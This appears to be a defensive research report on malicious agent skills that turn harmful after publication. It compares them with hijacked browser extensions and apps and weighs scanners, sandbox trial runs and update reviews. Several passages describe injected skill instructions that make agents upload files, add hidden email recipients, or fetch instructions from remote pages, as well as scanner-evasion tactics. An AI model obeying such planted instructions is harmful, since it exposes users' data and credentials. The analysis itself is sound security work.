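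Orca exploited the interval between scans and the interval between installation and the next update. It also found that anyone could inflate the platform's install counts with simple web requests. If popularity triggers the second scan, an attacker might be able to fake popularity to trigger that scan early, while the skill is still clean, and then change the skill. Inflated counts would also attract users. The possibility of inflation is another reason not to treat a displayed total, such as the Paperclip family's, as a number of people, although nobody has shown that those counts were inflated.

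### How many malicious skills started out clean?

The skills in the best-known campaign on ClawHub seem to have been malicious from the start. In early 2026, Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), 335 of them used the same trick. Their documentation had a professional-looking prerequisites section that told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. Anyone could read this deceptive text on the day of the audit, and Koi described no earlier, harmless versions.

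The skills' names also suggest that the attackers planned the theft from the start. Some were misspellings of ClawHub, and others offered cryptocurrency wallets or lost Bitcoin. A look-alike name doesn't prove this, though, because the Paperclip copies also had look-alike names and were clean at first.

Snyk, another security company, found 76 malicious payloads in a sample of 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. This figure also doesn't show when the skills became malicious. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* explains that Snyk's scanners look for features such as hidden instructions, code that steals credentials, and downloads from unknown sites. The scanners check what a skill contains at the time of the scan, so a skill that was malicious in its first version would get the same label as one that became malicious in its tenth. Most of the 76 were probably malicious from the start, given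 how little the marketplaces checked at the time, but Snyk's data doesn't prove this.

Two larger campaigns also relied mainly on fakes. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign in which the security company Island found roughly 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. The attackers copied real projects and added malware for people to download, and more than 600 listings for these repositories appeared on public registries of AI tools. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that 413 of the 487 malicious repositories in the TrojanPony campaign were fake copies of tools or skills. On 29 November, three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed one of them, with passes from three security scanners.

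| Attack or sample | What researchers counted | State when first published |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 1 MCP server | Clean |
| Paperclip campaign | At least 6 skills | Clean for six days |
| TrojanPony, stolen account | 20 repositories, mostly or entirely ordinary software | Clean |
| ClawHub campaign | 341 skills | Apparently malicious |
| FakeGit | Over 800 repositories posing as skills or MCP servers | Apparently malicious |
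| TrojanPony, fake copies | 413 repositories | Apparently malicious |
| Snyk's sample | 76 malicious payloads | Unknown |

About 1,550 skills and repositories in the table appear to have been malicious from the start, while fewer than 30 entries were clean at first and turned malicious later, and most of those were not skills. The first group includes many near-identical copies, so it represents far fewer than 1,550 separate decisions by attackers. It also counts skills and repositories together, although one repository can hold several skills. The difference is still large enough to show that attackers have mostly published malicious code from the start rather than adding it later.

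The table can't be used to calculate how often skills change after installation, because the surveys checked each skill only once. They would count a skill as clean even if an attacker planned to alter it later, and they would count an already altered skill as malicious without recording that it had once been harmless. A survey of skills.sh on 8 July would have counted the Paperclip skills' own files as harmless, and one on 20 July would have counted them among the ordinary fakes.

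Changes to a page outside the skill are even harder to count. flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit*, a critical re-examination of Snyk's findings, reports that 4.5% of flagged skills kept their payload outside the folder, while 3.2% had a confirmed dangerous payload inside it. A scanner that reads only the folder cannot examine the outside payloads or detect changes to them. However, a payload kept outside the folder may have been malicious from the start. The ClawHub skills, for example, also sent users to outside downloads that were apparently malicious from the beginning.

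Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely, and scanners disagree about which ones are, so nobody can say with confidence how many malicious skills used to be harmless. Liu et al. (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, flagged 5.2% of skills as likely to be malicious, nearly three times Snyk's share. They looked for suspicious patterns, while Snyk counted 76 payloads it had identified as malicious. Koi's 12% came from one marketplace during one campaign. The Next Web cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged.

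There are much better figures for how many skills could change through something outside their folder. PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills from leading marketplaces used an outside package or web address. AIR's survey of 142,836 skills, which Li and colleagues cite, found only one in eight because it counted only outside sources of instructions that it classed as untrusted. Both companies sell security products, and both figures include skills that use outside material for good reasons, such as reading a tool's official documentation. The number of skills that have changed for the worse could be a tiny fraction of either figure.

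Few of the malicious skills that researchers have caught seem to have turned malicious after publication, but the true frequency is unknown. Better checks at publication would do more against the known fakes than monitoring updates would. A few changed skills can still do a lot of damage. If the displayed counters are even roughly right, the six or so Paperclip copies reached far more machines than most fakes do. Researchers could get a real rate by reading the first published version of every skill confirmed as malicious. GitHub's history and ClawHub's version records should make that possible for many of them, at least where the marketplace kept the records after removing the skill. For skills that rely on outside pages, someone would have to save copies of those pages from the day of listing onwards.

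## Why attackers wait, and what older software stores learned

An attacker who waits risks that someone will remove the skill or users will lose interest before the attack. Waiting can still be worthwhile if a clean skill keeps gaining users, since a later attack can reach all of them. Attackers had the same opportunity with browser extensions, phone apps and code packages years before skills existed, and the stores for these products have tried several rules to prevent such attacks.

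### What a publisher loses by cheating

Suppose a publisher earns *v* in each period from honest work, through sponsorship, say, or paid jobs that the skill brings in. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is today's value of one dollar that arrives a period from now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the income will dry up anyway. Honest income from the next period onwards is then worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). A betrayal, such as an update that steals passwords, brings in *G* once and ends that income. If the publisher also forfeits a deposit or pays a penalty, worth *P* together, betrayal pays when

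*G* > *dv*/(1 − *d*) + *P*

Say the author of pdf-processing earns $200 a month from it, and *d* is 0.98. Future honest income is worth 0.98 × 200 / 0.02, or $9,800. If stolen data fetches 50 cents per installed copy and there is no deposit, betrayal pays once the skill has more than 19,600 installs. A deposit of $5,000 would raise that threshold to 29,600.

These dollar figures are invented. The important difference is that *G* rises with every copy of a free skill, while the $200 stays the same. If the author earned a cent per user per month instead, honest income would be worth 49 cents per user, and popularity would hardly add to the temptation. The deterrent effect of a penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught. With a one-in-ten chance, a $5,000 penalty deters as much as a certain $500 penalty.

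The same calculation explains why honest authors sell. An author who is tired of the project and expects to drop it soon might have a *d* of 0.8, which makes the future income worth only $800. A buyer who plans to steal can offer several times that and still profit, and the author can sell without knowing about the plan.

An attacker with no honest income to protect only has to choose when to attack. With *d* at 0.98, the attacker gains by waiting another month if the number of users will grow by more than about 2% in that month. If there is also a 10% chance each month that someone removes the skill as a look-alike, the growth must exceed about 13%. Attackers gain little by waiting if they have to draw each victim to a fake skill through a search result or an advertisement, which may be why most of the malicious skills found so far seem to have been malicious from the start.

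### When a new account costs nothing

The $9,800 threshold holds only if a publisher who cheats loses the income for good. If the publisher can open a new account and rebuild the business in three months, the loss is only three months' income, or about $576. At 50 cents a copy, cheating becomes profitable at about 1,150 installs, and the publisher can do it again under another name.

Attackers have little left to lose if they copy someone else's work, because they don't have to write the skill themselves or give up honest income from it. The Paperclip attacker copied a whole project. Among 157 confirmed malicious skills, Liu and colleagues found a presentation skill that was almost identical to a legitimate one. The copy had 487 lines to the original's 484, and the extra lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. A single publisher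 had made 85 of the 157 from one template, changing the brand name each time.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models what a community loses when people can freely take new identities. Players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 and the partner gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name, so punishing whoever cheated last time is enough to keep nearly everyone honest, as long as players can't change names. If they can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer with an empty record.

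Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers have to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established players cheat them just often enough that starting again under a new name isn't worth it. If a share α of the players leaves each period and newcomers take their places, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α). When a tenth of the players leave each period, the average is about 0.95 instead of 1. They prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers get cheated too because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

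On a marketplace, the dues might be a low ranking or a waiting period for new publishers. ClawHub's requirement of a week-old GitHub account amounts to very small dues. The model also makes deterrence look easier than it is for software. A cheat in the model harms one partner at a time and gains one extra unit, whereas a publisher can cheat every user with one update. Each name in the model also belongs to one player for life, and Friedman and Resnick mention earlier work on traded names but don't address that problem.

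Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for a name. An entry fee lets users trust newcomers at once, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps poor, honest people out. Chrome has long charged new extension developers $5, and Google Play charges app developers $25, which is trivial next to a *G* of thousands. Publishers could instead post a bond that they forfeit for misconduct, but this needs a central authority to judge each case. Friedman and Resnick saw that as a drawback because people on the internet distrusted authorities, but a marketplace already removes listings and could also decide when a publisher forfeits a bond.

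Their preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks the person's identity and certifies the pseudonym through an encrypted exchange, without learning what the pseudonym is. A banned publisher could then return only under an uncertified pseudonym, which users would have reason to distrust. Someone could still borrow another person's identity to get a second certified pseudonym, or buy an account that already has a good record.

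### Why a changed skill keeps its old numbers

Marketplaces usually count installs per listing, and a listing keeps its name when its contents change. If 40,000 people install pdf-processing while it is clean, and the author then adds a line that steals invoices, the next visitor still sees 40,000 installs. Stars, reviews and any ranking based on them also carry over.

Stores sensibly keep the count after an update, because most updates are maintenance and resetting it after every spelling correction would punish authors for fixing their work. The total is also some evidence that the publisher has probably kept many people satisfied. But that evidence loses its value if someone else has bought or stolen the account.

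A site could show how many people have installed the current version, next to the total number of installs and the date of the last change. That would help a user who arrives soon after a bad update. It would have helped less with the Paperclip copies, because most of their installs probably came after the change.

### event-stream, 2018

event-stream was a small JavaScript package for handling streams of data, and in 2018 developers downloaded it about two million times a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned more than 400 packages and had done little on this one for two years. That summer a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them the right to publish. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, trace what followed. The newcomer made several harmless edits and on 9 September added a dependency, flatmap-stream,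 which was harmless too. event-stream didn't ask for an exact version of it, so when someone released a malicious version on 5 October, computers that installed event-stream started fetching that one.

By then right9ctrl had removed the dependency from event-stream's newest release, 4.0.0. A developer who read the current source code would have found nothing wrong. But many projects were set to accept any version compatible with 3.3.5, so they kept getting 3.3.6, which still fetched flatmap-stream.

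The malicious code used the package description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, as a decryption key, so in any other project it stayed encrypted and did nothing. In Copay, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia. Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* puts the downloads at 8 million, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* says most developers who installed the package would have suffered no harm.

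The malicious code was discovered by luck, because it happened to use an outdated encryption function that triggered a warning. A developer reported the odd warning on 29 October. Three weeks later another developer suspected an attack, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious release. Grander and Tal think the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning. Tarr could do nothing because he no longer had publishing rights to his own package.

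### The Great Suspender, 2020

The Great Suspender was a Chrome extension that saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep. It had about two million users when its creator, Dean Oemcke, sold it in June 2020 without naming the buyer. In October the new owner published a version that loaded a script from another website, whose address resembled a legitimate analytics tool's.

McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, describes how a few users investigated an extension. He had found the problem only because he was bored and looked for a list of changes, which didn't exist. The published extension also didn't match its public source code. When investigators opened the script's address directly, the server returned a harmless copy, so they never established exactly what the real script did.

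According to CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, an entry in the open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, one user had strong evidence by 6 November that the script was not the real analytics tool. Google removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the malicious release. The owner had already published a version without the script, but most copies never received it, apparently because the malicious version had turned off automatic updates.

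McConnell also explains why the alarm didn't last. People who discovered the malware uninstalled the extension and had no reason to stay in the discussion, which went quiet for weeks at a time. Newer, unrelated complaints pushed the warnings down the page, while new visitors to the store still saw an extension with two million users.

### ShadyPanda, reported in 2025

In December 2025 Koi reported that a group it calls ShadyPanda had infected 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users over seven years. Only five of the group's extensions, with about 300,000 users, fit the pattern of waiting before an attack. They had worked normally for years, and some had earned Google's "Featured" or "Verified" badges. In mid-2024 an automatic update gave all five a program that contacted a server every hour, downloaded new code and ran it. The program remained in the extensions for over a year.

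The other 4 million users had installed five different Edge extensions from the same publisher, launched around 2023. Koi describes two of them as spyware but doesn't show that they started out clean. They were still in the Edge store when Koi published. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes 3 million of their downloads to one extension, WeTab.

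Koi says the group learned to wait from experience. In 2023 the group published 145 extensions that secretly earned commissions on users' purchases, and stores removed its next, more aggressive extensions within weeks or months. But three of the five extensions involved in the long wait date from 2018 or 2019, years before the group supposedly learned to wait. The group may have been waiting all along, or it may have bought those extensions from honest developers. Koi sells a product that monitors extensions after installation, so it benefits from arguing that the wait was deliberate, though the dates of the updates don't depend on that argument.

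### Android apps that changed after approval

iRecorder, a screen recorder, entered Google Play in September 2021 with no malicious features. An update in August 2022 let it record sound through the phone's microphone and steal files. ESET (2023), the security company that found it, counted over 50,000 installs by March 2023, and Google removed the app after ESET's alert. The attack lasted nine months at most. Users saw no new permission request, since a screen recorder already needs the microphone and access to files. ESET found no evidence on whether the developer had planned this from the start or someone else had added the code.

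According to Krebs on Security (2023), the criminals behind Anatsa, a program that steals from bank accounts, routinely buy abandoned file-management apps or build their own, then let them gather users before adding malicious code. They choose PDF viewers and similar apps because these already have permission to change other files.

One such file reader appeared on Google Play on 7 May 2025. According to The Record, the malicious update went out between 24 and 30 June, and the app had over 50,000 downloads. The Hacker News' *Anatsa Android Banking Trojan* (2025) cites an estimate of 90,000 and adds that the app reached its highest rank, fourth among free tools, on 29 June, which fell within the week it was infecting phones. ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025) exposed the campaign on 8 July.

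| Case | Time spent harmless | Reach | Turned malicious | Time until removal or public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Two months (flatmap-stream) | 8 million downloads, few known victims | 5 October 2018 | 52 days |
| The Great Suspender | Four months after the sale | About 2 million users | October 2020 | About four months |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Up to about five years | About 300,000 users | Mid-2024 | About a year and a half |
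| iRecorder | 11 months | Over 50,000 installs | August 2022 | Nine months at most |
| Anatsa file reader | About six weeks | 50,000 to 90,000 downloads | 24 June 2025 | Two weeks at most |

The last column affects the publisher's calculation because spyware earns money for as long as it runs. *G* is roughly the monthly takings multiplied by the months until someone stops it, so halving the time to detection would cut *G* by about half, even without a deposit or fine.

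Outsiders made all five discoveries. The stores' reviews may still stop some bad updates, since nobody writes reports about the ones that reviewers reject.

### What the stores changed

Google reviews both new Chrome extensions and updates to existing ones. But Koi says the stores analyze extensions at submission and then trust them, and ShadyPanda's update got through. McConnell blames the delay over The Great Suspender on slow work and too few staff. A comment under his article says Firefox is stricter, regularly vetting a list of recommended extensions and asking developers for source code that reviewers can rebuild.

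Stores also require new consent when software requests more permissions. If an update to a Chrome extension needs a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Android asks the user before an app first uses the microphone or another sensitive function. Since version 11, Android has also withdrawn permissions from apps the user hasn't opened for months. ESET recommends that feature as protection against changes like iRecorder's, although it doesn't affect apps in regular use.

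Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code came with Manifest V3, a newer extension format. An extension may still fetch data, but all the code it runs must be in the package that Google reviews. When Google was introducing the format, McConnell expected it to make attacks like the one on The Great Suspender much easier to identify. He didn't expect it to stop the attack on Nano Defender, an extension with over 200,000 users that began collecting their data soon after its developer sold it.

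Google Play similarly requires apps to update through the store and bars them from downloading executable code from anywhere else. In August 2023, Google's security team warned that attackers were getting around its checks by submitting a harmless app that later downloaded the malicious part (Paganini, 2023, *Attackers use dynamic code loading to bypass Google Play store’s malware detections*). One example was SharkBot, which posed as an antivirus app and then downloaded a full version that could steal banking logins. Google labels apps that break the rules as backdoors, according to NoypiGeeks.

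### Did the rules work?

There is good evidence that attackers had to change their methods, but none here that attacks became rarer. ShadyPanda's extensions carried their own JavaScript interpreter, a program that reads code as data and runs it, which Koi explains got around the browser's restrictions on running outside code. Chrome was still phasing out the older extension format in mid-2024, so the case isn't a clean test of the ban. Still, an attacker would have little reason to include an interpreter if downloaded code could run directly.

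Much the same happens on Android. Zscaler found that newer Anatsa installers still download the malicious part after installation, even though Google Play forbids this. The installers first check that they are running on a real phone, not a simulated one used for testing. That check suggests that Google's tests catch simpler attempts.

Attackers can get around consent prompts by choosing software that already has the permissions they need. iRecorder had them, and so do the PDF viewers that the Anatsa group prefers. The Great Suspender's new owner instead made small changes shortly before the malicious update that gave the extension a plausible reason to intercept web requests.

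Attacks on extensions have continued. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) warned that attackers had put code for stealing login sessions into legitimate extensions. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* describes another group of malicious extensions. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed them from their stores, but people who had already installed them remained at risk. Reports of single campaigns don't show whether the rules reduced such attacks. That would require comparing how often extensions turned malicious before and after each rule, and allowing for changes in how hard researchers were looking.

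### Where skills are different

The incentive is almost the same for skills. A skill's publisher can build up a record and then use it, or sell it to someone who will, and free accounts make both easier. Liu and colleagues compare malicious skills in early 2026 with browser extensions around 2012, about two years before advanced attackers began to target extensions at scale. The forecast this implies deserves less confidence, because it rests on levels of sophistication that the researchers defined themselves, and over half of their sample came from one publisher.

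Chrome delivered ShadyPanda's malicious version automatically, but many users update skills by hand, so a bad update to a skill spreads more slowly among people who already have it, and so does the fix. An attacker can avoid the delay by changing a web page that the skill reads instead of updating the skill.

Asking users to approve new permissions would rarely help with skills as they work now. A browser extension needs approval to access another website, but the pdf-processing skill can already use whatever the agent can use, so a malicious update would need no new permissions.

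The ban on remote code is the hardest rule to transfer to agent skills. It works in a browser, to the extent that it does, because the browser can usually tell code from data. If an extension downloads a list of invoice layouts, the browser treats the list as text. An agent that downloads the same list may find an instruction in it to send the invoices elsewhere, and may obey. ShadyPanda had to sneak in an interpreter to run the code it downloaded, but an agent can already act on downloaded instructions. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the flaws in their malicious skills in the written instructions and under 9% in scripts, so a rule that covers only script files would miss most of them.

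A marketplace could ban remote text as well, but that would also block the many skills that use outside material for good reasons. A narrower rule would let an agent read outside pages but stop it from downloading and running programs. That would have blocked the malware in the Paperclip campaign and the script in AIR's web-design experiment. It would also cover many of the malicious skills already in circulation, since 118 of the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed ran code from outside. Without the publisher of 85 near-identical skills, the share falls to a little under half.

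The agent program would have to enforce such a rule, because the marketplace can inspect only the folder. Even then, the rule would not stop an attack that needs no program. One skill in the same study contained an instruction to add a hidden recipient to the user's emails and not mention it. An attacker could put the same instruction on a web page, and the agent could follow it using the email access it already had.

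## Review at publication and review of every update

A marketplace can inspect a skill's folder before listing it and again whenever the publisher changes it, though it can't control what an agent does on a user's machine. The four available inspection methods are static scanning, reading by a language model, human review and trial runs. A second review can find only what these methods can detect, so whether reviewing every update is worthwhile depends largely on their error rates.

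### What scanners, models and people can find

A static scanner examines files without running them. Some search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that deletes files or a password left in a script. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that ClawHub uses, passes the files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against reputation lists. If several engines detect a known password stealer in pdf-processing, the skill is almost certainly malicious. A clean result means only that nothing matched. OpenClaw warned when it adopted VirusTotal that a skill can use ordinary language to make an agent do harm without matching any virus signature.

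A language model can read those instructions and assess whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. It might flag a PDF tool that opens the browser's saved passwords, for example, because the tool has no reason to do so. Its assessment is an informed opinion about the text, and it can correctly identify a problem without showing bad intent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that ClawHub rated suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer wrote it. The skill controlled Roku television devices as advertised, but it also accepted commands through the messaging app Telegram, without clear access control or adequate disclosure.

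Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners' results for 67,453 ClawHub skills in May 2026. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model, flagged 49% of the skills. VirusTotal flagged 8% and a pattern scanner 7%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by just one, and only 468 were flagged by all three.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 it judged suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. A skill that passes one scanner may still have the problems another looks for. The 73% probably overstates how well VirusTotal detects malicious skills, because the model that issues ClawHub's verdicts receives VirusTotal's result as input. ClawHub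 also judged 50 skills malicious that none of the three scanners had flagged, using evidence such as who published them.

These comparisons don't show which scanner was right. To find out, Xiong and Zhang had two annotators with security experience read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion and flagged 69 skills. A flag meant a definite concern that deserved human attention, a much wider category than malice.

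The sample came from a pool of 276 skills. Xiong and Zhang estimate that ClawHub's model-based scanner found 61% of the skills in the pool that people would flag, while VirusTotal found 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. About a third of the skills the model-based scanner flagged were ones that people would have let through. People would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The pool contained only skills whose files still matched copies from March, so the rates may differ for skills that change often.

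Human reviewers can weigh purpose and context, and a publisher can explain an odd-looking instruction to them. But reviewers are slow, and they read the same files as the model, so they could easily have passed AIR's web-design skill. Human approval means that a reviewer found the purpose, disclosures and safeguards adequate on the day of the review.

Attackers can also rewrite a malicious skill until it passes a particular scanner, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that a skill is safe if its author has already tested versions of it on that scanner.

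### What a clean trial run proves

In a trial run, an agent uses the skill on an isolated machine containing fake files and passwords, while a tester records what the agent does. If the agent sends the passwords to a stranger, that is strong evidence that the skill is harmful, but a run in which nothing bad happens is harder to interpret.

Suppose the skill misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the tester makes *n* independent runs that are typical of those uses. The chance that every run is clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

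(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the skill misbehaves in less than about 3% of uses. If 40,000 people each open one invoice a day with the skill, a 3% failure rate could still mean 1,200 stolen invoices a day. Bringing the limit down to one use in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

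The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If extract.py contains an instruction to start sending invoices elsewhere on 1 September, a thousand ordinary runs in March will all be clean, and so would any further runs that month. The tester will correctly conclude that the failure rate in March is below 0.3%, but the skill will still steal every invoice in September. Random testing is also poor at finding triggers that depend on the user. If the skill attacks only one user in a thousand, a random sample of 100 test users has about a 10% chance of including a target.

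A tester can do better by reading the skill first. A tester who notices the date in extract.py can set the test machine's clock to September and run the skill again. Tests chosen this way don't represent ordinary use, so the 3/*n* limit doesn't apply to them, but they are much more likely to reveal hidden behaviour.

### Runtime Skill Audit

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) automates this kind of targeted testing for OpenClaw. A language model reads the skill's folder and lists the tools, files and accounts the skill might touch, along with known attack patterns it resembles. The system then writes plausible user requests aimed at what the model listed. For a skill that organises files, it might put a fake login file among the documents and ask the agent to tidy the folder.

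The agent carries out each request in an isolated environment with only that skill enabled. If the skill needs an outside service such as Gmail, the system supplies a fake one that records what the agent tries to do. If a run crashes because a file is missing, a repair step adds the file and reruns the test, so that a crash isn't counted as a pass. The system then judges the skill from the log of commands, file access and network requests.

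One malicious skill in the test set, report-brief-sync, posed as a helper for summarising reports. Its script was designed to check whether a report contained the word "continuity" or "archive" and, if so, to piece together the location of the agent's login file and prepare to send the file to an outside server. During the trial run, the agent inspected the script and refused to run it. The system still rated the skill harmful, because the log included the code that the agent had read.

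Lan and Xiao tested the system on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. It caught 44 of the malicious ones (88%) and wrongly flagged four harmless ones (8%). The most accurate static scanner in the comparison caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%. A version of that scanner with a language model added caught 98%, but it also flagged 90% of the harmless skills, so its warnings barely distinguished malicious skills from harmless ones.

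With only 50 skills in each group, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%, and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 19%. The malicious skills also came from research benchmarks, not marketplaces, and real attackers may hide malicious behaviour better or worse. Lan and Xiao acknowledge that a skill can pass and still contain behaviour that depends on an untested input, an outside condition or a long series of interactions. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate way to assess a skill's risk, but too demanding to apply easily to a whole registry.

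### Treating an update as a new submission

A marketplace can review each update as if it were a new submission. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) built a test system, SkillSec-Eval, to measure how well this works. They started with 327 harmless public skills and created attacks on them.

In the test of first submissions, rules checked each skill's signature, file hashes, version history and permissions, and searched for dangerous commands. A language model then processed the skill's description, requested permissions and instructions, and output one word, "safe" or "malicious".

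| Check on first submission | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model only | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Rules, then language model | 7.9% | 20.0% |

Combining rules with a model works much better than using either alone because they catch different attacks. A rule can detect that someone altered a file after the author signed it, which a model can't detect by reading the text. The model can detect when a harmless description doesn't match the instructions below it. However, the model also causes all the false alarms, and publishers would soon complain if a marketplace rejected one honest skill in five.

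The test of updates used a different check. The system first confirmed that a new version came from the right publisher and imported only permitted packages. It then converted the old and new instructions into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and flagged the update if the two vectors were too far apart.

The attacks included requests for extra permissions, injected instructions, replaced tools, compromised dependencies and impostor publishers. The system caught 92.5% of the malicious updates but also flagged 37% of the honest ones. Badhe and Tiwari compare this with a marketplace that checks nothing and so lets every malicious update through. That baseline is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about how real marketplaces perform.

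The distance between two texts shows how much an author changed, but it is a poor guide to whether the change is harmful. An author who reorganises SKILL.md to make it clearer may produce a large distance, while an attacker who adds one sentence telling the agent to copy invoices to another address may produce a very small one. Badhe and Tiwari report that honest rewrites often set off the check and that some injected instructions stayed below the threshold. Small edits matter because, as Wang and colleagues found, adding a single rule can produce most of a revision's effect on an agent.

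The 37% therefore comes from a fairly crude method, and no language model judged the updates. Badhe and Tiwari don't name the model that judged first submissions or give the number of updates they tested, so their results can't show whether newer models do better. An obvious next experiment would be to show a current model the old and new versions of a skill and ask whether each changed line serves the skill's stated purpose.

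ClawHub's results suggest that a strong model would help but not solve the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the marketplace's verdicts. A similar model probably did the reviews that Xiong and Zhang examined in June, which missed 39% of the skills that people would flag. Those reviews covered whole skills, though, and a short list of changes may be easier to judge.

### Why most flagged updates would be honest

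Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when malicious updates are rare. Suppose publishers submit 10,000 updates and 10 are malicious. At SkillSec-Eval's rates, the check catches about nine of the 10. It also flags 37% of the 9,990 benign updates, or 3,696. A person who reads all 3,705 flagged updates will find one malicious update for about every 400 benign ones. At ten minutes per update, the reading takes about 620 hours.

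The ratio of 10 malicious updates in 10,000 is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If 100 of the 10,000 updates were malicious, the reviewer would still read about 40 honest updates for each malicious one. For half the flags to be correct in the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 37% to about 0.1%.

A marketplace could reduce the load by using a lightweight check to decide which updates get a more resource-intensive one. The table below applies the error rates of SkillSec-Eval's update check and Runtime Skill Audit to the same 10,000 updates. The last row assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, since a well-hidden attack may get past both.

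| Check | Malicious updates caught, of 10 | Honest updates flagged | Honest flags per malicious update caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSec-Eval's update check | 9 | 3,696 | 400 |
| Runtime Skill Audit on every update | 9 | 799 | 91 |
| Runtime Skill Audit on updates flagged by SkillSec-Eval | 8 | 296 | 36 |

With both checks, a person would have about 304 updates to read, or 50 hours' work. The marketplace would have to do about 3,700 trial runs and would miss one more attack. Lan and Xiao measured their rates on whole skills, so their system may do better or worse on updates. Still, the calculation shows that a check with many false alarms can be useful for choosing what to examine next, even if an alarm would be a bad reason to reject an update.

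### How often the check would run

Skills in active development change quickly. *How Agent Skills Evolve* reconstructed the history of 84,200 GitHub skills from 750,898 commits, or saved sets of changes. It found that 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other, and only 6% came more than a month apart. Skills that change often count more heavily in these figures because each gap between changes is counted separately. The study also left out skills with three or fewer commits. Even among the skills it kept, 58.5% had fewer than five changes after creation, while 4% had more than 20.

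The study covers about 667,000 changes, not counting the commit that created each skill. If nearly all of these changes were benign, a check with a 37% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 247,000 of them.

A marketplace would have fewer updates to review if publishers grouped several commits into each release. In June 2026, 41% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version. Cao and colleagues found that most of the software-engineering skills they collected from ClawHub had never changed after their first release, although one had reached 72 versions. Some of the long histories were mostly repeated releases with no real change, which a marketplace could approve by comparing files. Reviewing every change to the same skill would take more work on skills.sh than on ClawHub, because any commit on skills.sh can reach the next user.

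*How Agent Skills Evolve* also examined 876 edits that authors had made to improve security. The researchers ran two scanners before and after each edit and counted the high-risk and critical findings. With Cisco's scanner, the count fell after 15.2% of the edits and rose after 12.5%. With Snyk's, it fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. Most edits changed neither count.

Many of the edits may have achieved little, or the scanners may have been unable to recognise what the edits achieved. Either way, these scanners would barely help a marketplace tell a security fix from any other edit. If a marketplace used Cisco's scanner to automatically block updates that increased the number of serious findings, it would block about one security fix in eight, and users would keep the faulty version.

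### What starts a new review today

ClawHub audits each new release with VirusTotal, SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and its own risk analysis, according to OpenClaw. The current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub sensibly rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix.

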